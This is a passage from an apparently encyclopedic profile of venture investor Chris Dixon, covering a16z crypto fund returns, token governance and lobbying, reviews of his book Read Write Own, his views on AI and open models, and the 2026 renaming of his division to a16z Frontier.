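By October 2022 the first fund had paid its investors roughly three times its original size, Weinberg reported, or about $1 billion. That was a sixth of the fund's peak value, but still an excellent result after four years. The average 2018 venture fund had reached about 1.7 times its money by then, even with paper gains included.

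The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022 that the firm's flagship crypto fund had lost around 40% in the first half of the year, while other venture funds had lost 10 to 20%. Blockworks' *Flagship A16z Crypto Fund Lost 40% in First Half of 2022* specifies that the loss was in the first fund, from 2018, and not across all $7.6 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because tokens are priced daily, while most venture funds hold private shares whose official value may not change until the next funding round.

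Investors in the first fund still had large gains. The later funds had bought at higher prices, and the tokens of 18 start-ups in the firm's portfolio had fallen by an average of 68% in six months. But Dixon told The Block that most of the $4.5 billion fund, the firm's largest crypto fund, was still unspent in December 2022, so it could do much of its buying after the crash (*a16z crypto funds still have billions to deploy, says co-founder Chris Dixon*, 2022). The firm had also not invested in FTX, the exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

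Payouts have continued since, and by September 30, 2024, the first fund had returned about five times its investors' money, according to Renbarger and Newcomer (2025) in *Andreessen Horowitz DPI Numbers Show Pre-2015 Vintages & Crypto Driving Returns*. Weiss (2026), in *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink*, gives their exact figure as 5.4 after fees. If investors had paid in the full $350 million, the fund had returned about $1.9 billion. That is outstanding for a fund of that year, but less than a third of the $6.2 billion the fund was supposedly worth in 2021.

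The combined assets of the four funds then fell by almost 40% in 2025, to $9.5 billion. Unlike the fall in 2022, this one was at least partly due to the firm paying money back from its first three funds. One of Weiss's sources said that the firm timed the payouts to that year's high prices. The remaining assets still exceeded the $7.6 billion the four funds had raised, so the group is ahead on paper, but the larger funds are far below the first fund's multiple of 17.7. Even if the three later funds had held all of the four funds' roughly $16 billion in 2024, that would have been only about twice what they raised.

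The successes differed somewhat from those the 2018 thesis had promised. Weiss (2026) notes in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund* that many of the best investments were in exchanges and financial infrastructure, including Anchorage, Uniswap and Kalshi, a market for betting on future events. Attempts to replace the big platforms have done worse. Farcaster, a social network meant to be a Twitter without a controlling company, decided in 2026 to return all $180 million its investors had put in, as Weiss and Schwartz (2026) report in *Venture giant a16z crypto targeting around $2 billion for its fifth fund*. Dixon replied to such criticism by calling finance "the foundation and proving ground for everything else".

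### Who owns a decentralized network?

In December 2021, Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, attacked the idea of Web3, the name for internet services built on blockchains. He wrote that venture capitalists would own it, not users. Dixon blocked some of his critics on Twitter during the argument and later told Konrad that he "may have overreacted".

The problem came up in a vote at Uniswap, where token holders had to choose which company's technology would connect the exchange to another blockchain. Andreessen Horowitz favored LayerZero, in which it had invested, over a competitor, Wormhole. Its position was unpopular, and critics accused the firm of "owning" a protocol that was meant to be open. Wormhole won in February 2023, so the firm did not control the outcome. But large holders have more influence than their share of the tokens suggests, because most holders don't vote. If only a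 tenth of all tokens are used to vote, someone with 4% of the total casts 40% of the votes.

The firm pointed out that it had handed voting rights to student clubs and nonprofits. That spread the votes, but the firm chose the recipients and still owned the tokens. Mary-Catherine Lader of Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the exchange, told Schwartz that decentralization means "fair, open access", not equal ownership. This standard is reasonable but lower than Dixon's in 2018, when he compared decisions by the community to democracy and contrasted them with those of "unaccountable groups of employees".

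Omid Malekan, who teaches at Columbia Business School, argued that crypto investors' incentives harm the projects they fund. Tokens can become sellable after as little as a year, far sooner than most start-ups are sold or listed, so an investor's obligation is "to cash out as soon as possible". He also thought that the most successful projects, Bitcoin and Ethereum, had needed little funding, and that raising a lot of money almost predicts failure. Uniswap, however, raised plenty of venture money and succeeded.

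Dixon agreed that short-term incentives are dangerous. He said he pushed for longer lock-up periods, during which investors may not sell, and had helped put a provision for them into proposed legislation. A spokesperson added in early 2024 that the crypto funds still held 94% of the tokens they had bought in private deals. A critic quoted in Protos' *The crypto bets of a16z crumble, early investors still profit* had accused the firm of selling at the top in late 2021 while claiming to hold on. Both claims could be true, because the first fund's early payouts came partly from bitcoin, ether (Ethereum's token) and Coinbase shares, and the 94% figure might not include any of these.

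The two defenses are in tension. A firm that keeps its tokens for years isn't dumping them on other holders, but it also keeps the votes. Ben Horowitz told Schwartz that he saw no tension, and compared buying tokens to buying web addresses in the early days of the internet. But Uniswap's tokens give their owners a vote on Uniswap, while owning a web address never gave anyone a vote on how the address system works.

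### Washington

Dixon also lobbied, which few venture capitalists do themselves. He argued that the SEC was targeting useful tokens and American companies such as Coinbase while worthless tokens and offshore exchanges flourished. His division hired former regulators and political staff, and by early 2024 he had donated to more than a dozen members of Congress who were friendly to crypto. Horowitz presented the effort as a defense of "little tech" against large companies that already had lobbyists. The firm also had a financial interest in the effort, since the law would affect the value of its tokens.

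On February 12, 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts in the United States, named Dixon to its new 35-member Innovation Advisory Committee. Markets Media printed the official membership list, and Bitcoinist quotes Dixon's statement that he was honored and wanted to help develop "clear rules of the road for crypto founders". The committee can only advise, but Bloomberg Government's *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers* (2026) described it as a sign of the industry's growing influence.

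In 2025 President Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, a former commissioner who had written about crypto for a16z, to chair the CFTC, but the post went to Michael Selig.

The committee first met on August 20, 2026, to discuss crypto, AI and prediction markets, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Selig said at the meeting that if Congress did not pass the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate digital assets, he would have his staff propose rules under the agency's existing powers. Dixon's firm has a stake in the result. Kalshi is a prediction market, and the chief executives of Coinbase and Uniswap Labs sit on the committee with Dixon.

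## Read Write Own, his argument about AI, and the renamed fund, 2024 to 2026

Dixon began writing a book about crypto in October 2022, weeks before FTX collapsed and many people came to see crypto as little more than fraud. He told Schwartz that he felt sorry for himself at first, but then decided he could try to close the gap between his view of his work and the public's, which was wider than any he had known in his career. Random House published the book, *Read Write Own*, on January 30, 2024.

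### The argument of the book

The title of *Read Write Own* refers to three eras of the internet. The early web let people read. Companies such as Facebook then made it easy for anyone to write, by posting words and pictures. Dixon argues that blockchains will let users own part of the services they use.

Early networks such as email and the web are open protocols that nobody owns, so no company takes a cut. Dixon's main example of a protocol that lost is RSS, which lets people follow many websites and blogs in one program. Around 2008 he thought something like YouTube or Twitter could run on RSS, but RSS could not match YouTube's free hosting.

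Molly White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry, objects in *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, published in Citation Needed, that RSS is far from dead. Much of podcasting depends on it, and Dixon's own website has a working feed. She is right, but RSS has not produced a rival to YouTube, which is the failure that matters for Dixon's argument.

The book repeats his 2018 argument that company-owned networks attract users first and extract more from them later. He argues that blockchain networks can combine the merits of company-owned networks and open protocols. Tokens would pay for subsidies like YouTube's, and no company could raise the fees afterwards. Publishers Weekly's review of *Read Write Own* quotes his claim that blockchains can "establish inviolable rules in software", so that an app store, for instance, couldn't arbitrarily increase its cut.

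White points out that blockchains regularly change their code, and that Dixon himself describes how a community agrees to do it, so "inviolable" is too strong. The weaker claim that no company can change the rules alone is still valuable, but it depends on nobody holding too many of the votes.

### What 1,000 fans are worth

Much of the book's economic case rests on the take rate, the share of the money passing through a service that the service keeps. Dixon illustrated it for Cowen with an idea from the writer Kevin Kelly, that an artist can live on 1,000 true fans. If each fan pays $10 a month, that comes to $120,000 a year. Dixon put Spotify's take rate at 30% and YouTube's at about 50%, with these results:

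| Take rate | Service keeps per year | Artist gets per year | Fans needed for $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $120,000 | 1,000 |
| 30% | $36,000 | $84,000 | 1,429 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $60,000 | 2,000 |

Musicians on Spotify usually receive less than this, because record labels and others take their own shares.

The arithmetic assumes that the artist would have the same number of fans everywhere, but a large service helps people find music. An artist who would have 1,000 paying fans on her own site but 2,500 on a service that keeps half would earn $150,000 on the service, $30,000 more than on her own site.

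Dixon also recalled, without being sure of the number, that about 8,000 of Spotify's 8 million artists, or one in 1,000, make more than $50,000 a year. Abolishing a 30% take rate would raise an artist's income by 43%. That is a large gain for artists who already have an audience, but it would not turn many of the others into full-time musicians, because most of them have too few listeners.

### A bestseller with a dagger

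*Read Write Own* reached ninth place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list for sales in the week ending February 3, 2024, with a dagger indicating that the count included bulk purchases. Vice's *How Tech Firms Made a Crypto-Boosting Book an NYT Best Seller* identified some of the buyers. Electric Capital, a crypto investment firm that has invested alongside Andreessen Horowitz, bought 1,401 copies to give away. Its co-founder Avichal Garg explained that the distributor's previous record was 1,400 and that the order was meant to thank Dixon. Syndicate, a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had backed, bought copies for its staff.

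Andreessen Horowitz also bought copies for its own employees but did not disclose how many. A spokesperson said the firm understood that the *Times* did not count those copies, and called the ranking a sign that the book was "resonating with a variety of communities".

Electric Capital's order alone was large for this list. Vice cites a 2018 study that found nonfiction bestsellers at the low end sold around 2,000 copies. The *Times* does not reveal which bulk orders it counts, so it is impossible to tell whether the book would have made the list without them.

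### The reviews

Favorable reviews praised the book's explanation of blockchains more than its originality. Roberts (2024) called it "the most articulate overview of blockchain to date" but noted that books from 2016 had made similar arguments. Unchained, a crypto publication, described it as probably the best attempt yet to explain why crypto matters. Publishers Weekly called it "illuminating if technical".

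In a hostile review, White complained that Dixon had not identified a single blockchain project that provided a non-speculative service at scale. The closest he came was Helium, a network of small wireless stations that people host in return for tokens. According to Citation Needed, Helium was earning about $1,150 a month in usage fees while investors valued the company at $1.2 billion, or roughly 87,000 times its yearly fees.

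Roberts liked the book but independently made the same objection as the hostile reviewer, so Helium is probably a bad example. He called it a "colossal boondoggle" and noted that Dixon presents it as a success without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz was its main investor. He also wished the book had discussed the firm's failures, such as Dfinity, a "world computer" that had raised nearly $170 million and produced little.

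White also checked some of the sources. Dixon writes that the video game industry sold $36 billion of "virtual goods" in 2018, ten times what the music industry made from merchandise. The $36 billion covered all game revenue except hardware, including the games themselves.

In *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, Karpf mocked a passage in which Dixon finds it hard to imagine a world where people could not resell their house, even though renters already live in homes they cannot resell.

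Dixon responds to crypto's bad reputation by separating blockchains as computers from the "casino" of speculation. White thinks this lets him disown every project that fails. The distinction is also hard to maintain because users can speculate on the tokens that reward them. Axie Infinity, a game backed by Andreessen Horowitz, gave players something to own. According to Schwartz, workers in poorer countries put their savings into it and played it as a second job, but its success was brief.

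Another complaint was that the book attacks large platforms without mentioning that Dixon's firm had helped to finance them. He did address this with Schwartz, saying he had expected the internet to be much more fragmented, "and I was wrong about that". He added that an internet run by four companies would also mean the end of venture capital, so his firm has a commercial reason to want a different one.

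### Cowen's objection

Cowen interviewed Dixon in March 2025, when the paperback came out, and defended the platforms as a satisfied user. He called YouTube's search "amazing" and its recommendations useful, and said he had a better choice of music than 20 years earlier. He also suggested that a centralized service should innovate faster because its monopoly profits pay for innovation.

Dixon agreed that RSS had lost because it wasn't good enough. He replied that blockchain networks can pay subsidies too, and that open software has its own advantage because once someone has written a piece of it, anyone can build on it without writing it again. He compared the effect to compound interest and cited Linux, an open-source operating system that was "an uncoordinated mess" in the 1990s and now runs most data centers and Android phones.

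Linux is a strong example of what open code can do, but like Wikipedia, it succeeded without a token. It also never displaced Windows on ordinary desktop computers, where the convenience Cowen was talking about matters most.

Cowen then asked why nobody had urged him to try a new decentralized service in at least five years, although venture money was available. He had tried Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independently operated servers, and had not liked it. Dixon blamed Mastodon's design, but he also conceded that blockchains were succeeding "mostly in financial applications" and that the contest over social networks might be over. With 3 billion people using Facebook's apps, even a much better network might not win them over.

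A year before this concession, in January 2024, he had told Schwartz that few popular apps were possible "when it costs $10 for a transaction", and he hoped that blockchains would be powerful enough within 12 months. By the time he spoke to Cowen, a transfer on some networks took about a second and cost about a penny. The technical improvement had arrived roughly on time, but popular social apps had not followed, so high fees were probably not the main obstacle.

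Dixon emphasized one financial use, stablecoins, which are tokens backed by reserve assets and meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Companies used them to pay foreign invoices and move money between countries. He cited a Visa dashboard that showed $3.5 trillion in stablecoin transactions in the previous month, but he did not say how much of that was trading rather than payments.

Cowen worried about runs, in which holders all try to cash in their stablecoins at once. A bill then before Congress would require full reserves, but foreign issuers could hold less and offer higher returns. Dixon hoped that banks and companies like Visa would issue enough sound stablecoins to leave the others with little of the market. Cowen doubted that other countries would copy the American rules, and Dixon had no real answer.

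### AI and the open web

Dixon is enthusiastic about AI and told Cowen that he probably used chatbots more than Google. He worries about who will control it, because AI rewards companies that already have a lot of data and capital, and those companies can deliver new models through products that billions of people use.

Dixon compared AI with the internet and smartphones. By his rough estimate, about 90% of the stock market value created by the internet went to start-ups, while about 90% of the value created by smartphones went to established companies. He feared that AI would be more like smartphones, but admitted that he was biased as an investor in small companies and that this outcome could still be very good for society.

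But he also said the models might become a commodity, because technical tricks spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek had caught up quickly, using a staff he believed was about 150 people, and it gave its models away. If models became a commodity, power would lie more with the companies that own the data centers and have the customers than with those that train the models.

His most specific concern is the bargain between search engines and websites. For about 25 years, sites let Google copy short extracts of their pages in return for links that sent them readers, from whom they could earn money through advertisements or subscriptions. Nobody negotiated this "implicit covenant", as he calls it, and publishers often complained about it, but it worked reasonably well. A chatbot that gives the full answer breaks the bargain, because the reader no longer needs the link.

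Dixon's example was Stack Overflow, a site for programmers whose board he was once on. AI companies trained their models on its answers, and programmers now ask the models instead. He said its traffic had fallen by 80%, but he said "I don't know" just before the number and gave no source or starting date, so it is best to treat the figure as a guess. Programmers were early and heavy users of AI, so other kinds of site may lose readers more slowly. Dixon feared that those sites would decline too within about five years, leaving an internet like American television in the 1970s, with four channels.

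If websites disappear, AI companies will also lose a source of new training material. In the book, Dixon suggests that they might pay people to write it, and claims that "content farms" already do so. White found that neither of the articles Dixon cited described such farms, but one did mention that OpenAI trained on material from human trainers, so Dixon had a real practice in mind but described it poorly.

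### Blockchains or open models?

Dixon thinks blockchains could counter this concentration. In his book, he proposes using them to pay creators when AI companies train on their work and to help people recognize deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of a person's voice or image. He and Cowen also discussed AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf and could pay one another in stablecoins or bitcoin. His firm had invested in companies working on both.

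Payments between agents are the most plausible of these uses, because a blockchain can handle them by itself. A blockchain cannot make an AI company pay a writer. That takes a law or enough bargaining power, and Dixon himself expected Congress to settle the copyright question. A blockchain record of who published a video and when also does not show whether the video is genuine.

Asked about politics, Dixon said the future of AI would be most improved by "very strong open-source AI", which doesn't require a blockchain. He said it would give people a choice and let outsiders inspect the models. He thought people might soon get all their news from an AI, which would give its makers great influence.

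Cowen asked whether Peru's government would still be governing if it relied on foreign AI for its schools, treasury and defense. Dixon answered that it matters whether Peru can get a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because then Peruvians can adjust the model themselves. Cowen replied that a poor country would still need outside experts, perhaps from the AI company itself, to make it work. Dixon called these "hard questions" and conceded that some countries might lack the ability. Open models would give Peru more independence than a closed service, but perhaps not much more.

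Dixon has said little about AI safety. He mentioned it once in the interview, alongside copyright, as an issue Congress would have to decide. When Cowen suggested that AIs might create their own currencies, Dixon thought it quite possible and said it depended on "what we allow them to do". He did not discuss how to keep control of very capable systems, or the main safety objection to his proposal, which is that anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

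### Farcaster and the fifth fund

The sale of Farcaster in January 2026 tested Dixon's doubts about social networks. Investors had once valued Farcaster at $1 billion, but its founders sold it to Neynar and announced in the same week that they would repay the $180 million they had raised.

In *A crypto social media network’s failure raises an awkward question*, Roberts (2026) wrote that Farcaster had never attracted much more than bots and a small clique of venture capitalists. He argued that crypto's three great successes (bitcoin, stablecoins and decentralized finance) were all financial. He also quoted an observer who said that "Chris Dixon's Read Write Own era is over".

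Co-founder Dan Romero insisted the network was "not shutting down". He said it had about 250,000 monthly users in December 2025, according to The Block's *Farcaster to repay $180 million to venture backers*. That is more than a clique, but it comes to $720 of investment per user, and Facebook's apps have about 12,000 times as many users. The sale was also awkward for a network whose main attraction was that no company controlled it.

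On May 5, 2026, Dixon's division announced a $2.2 billion fifth fund, less than half the size of its fourth. This brought the total raised to $9.8 billion. Other crypto investors were already moving into AI, so Weiss asked whether this fund would do the same. A spokesperson replied that it was "100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs".

a16z's announcement, *$2.2B Crypto Fund V*, noted that stablecoin use kept growing even when the market fell. It also presented AI as a reason to invest in crypto, arguing that networks anyone could check would become more valuable because AI systems were "powerful and largely opaque" and a few companies ran most of the internet's infrastructure.

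### From crypto to Frontier

The exclusive focus on crypto lasted less than six months. On October 22, 2026, Dixon renamed the division a16z Frontier and opened the same $2.2 billion fund to start-ups in AI, robotics and other new technologies. He leads it with Andreessen, Horowitz and two general partners, Eddy Lazzarin and Guy Wuollet. Ali Yahya is leaving. Grigera Naón called the change a reversal of the May statement, though the firm will still invest in crypto. The division had already moved in this direction in June, when it led a $33 million round for Ornn, which develops financial products for the market in AI computing power.

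cdixon, the name under which Dixon published the announcement, gave several reasons. Banks and payment companies now use blockchains routinely, so it no longer makes much sense to define a company by whether it uses one. He had also backed futuristic technologies of other kinds since 2013. And he thought AI was now good enough to produce "native" uses, meaning things that people could not do before at all. He expected many of them to look like toys at first, as he had argued in 2010.

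The first reason explains why he dropped the word "crypto", but not why a crypto fund would buy shares in robotics companies. Money surely played a part too. According to Huxiu's *a16z“杀死”Crypto* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "a16z 'kills' crypto", venture investors worldwide invested $510 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to AI and only $10.8 billion, about 2%, to crypto. Paradigm and Katie Haun's firm had already broadened their funds.

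Huxiu concluded that blockchains had succeeded even though the story of Web3 had failed. Stablecoins and similar products are now mainstream, but many depend on central companies or on blockchains that only approved members can join. This fairly describes where the technology has spread, and it is close to what Dixon told Cowen the year before.

Tomlin (2026) responded to the renaming by collecting the firm's old forecasts in *A16z’s crypto predictions aged like milk*. In 2022 Dixon had announced "the golden era of web3" as the market was crashing. In 2023 Yahya had mocked "fair weather" investors for leaving crypto to chase AI.

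Other items on the list are weaker. Andreessen gave his 2014 prediction about bitcoin 20 years, so eight remain. Dixon's billion daily crypto users were a goal rather than a forecast. That goal was far off, since the firm's own 2025 estimate was 40 to 70 million monthly users.

The October text also gives blockchains a smaller role than the book did. *Read Write Own* presented them as the remedy for the power of large platforms, because they would lower take rates, give users a vote and let them move their followers and possessions between services. The May announcement still made much of that argument. In October Dixon wrote that blockchains would play "a significant role" as a fast, cheap way to move money, including between machines, and that both centralized and decentralized financial services could use them.

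He kept the idea that crypto can help a new network get started, which he had offered in the book as an answer to YouTube's subsidies. But he did not mention take rates or the dominance of a few companies. He discussed AI only as an opportunity and did not repeat his warning to Cowen that it tends to concentrate power.
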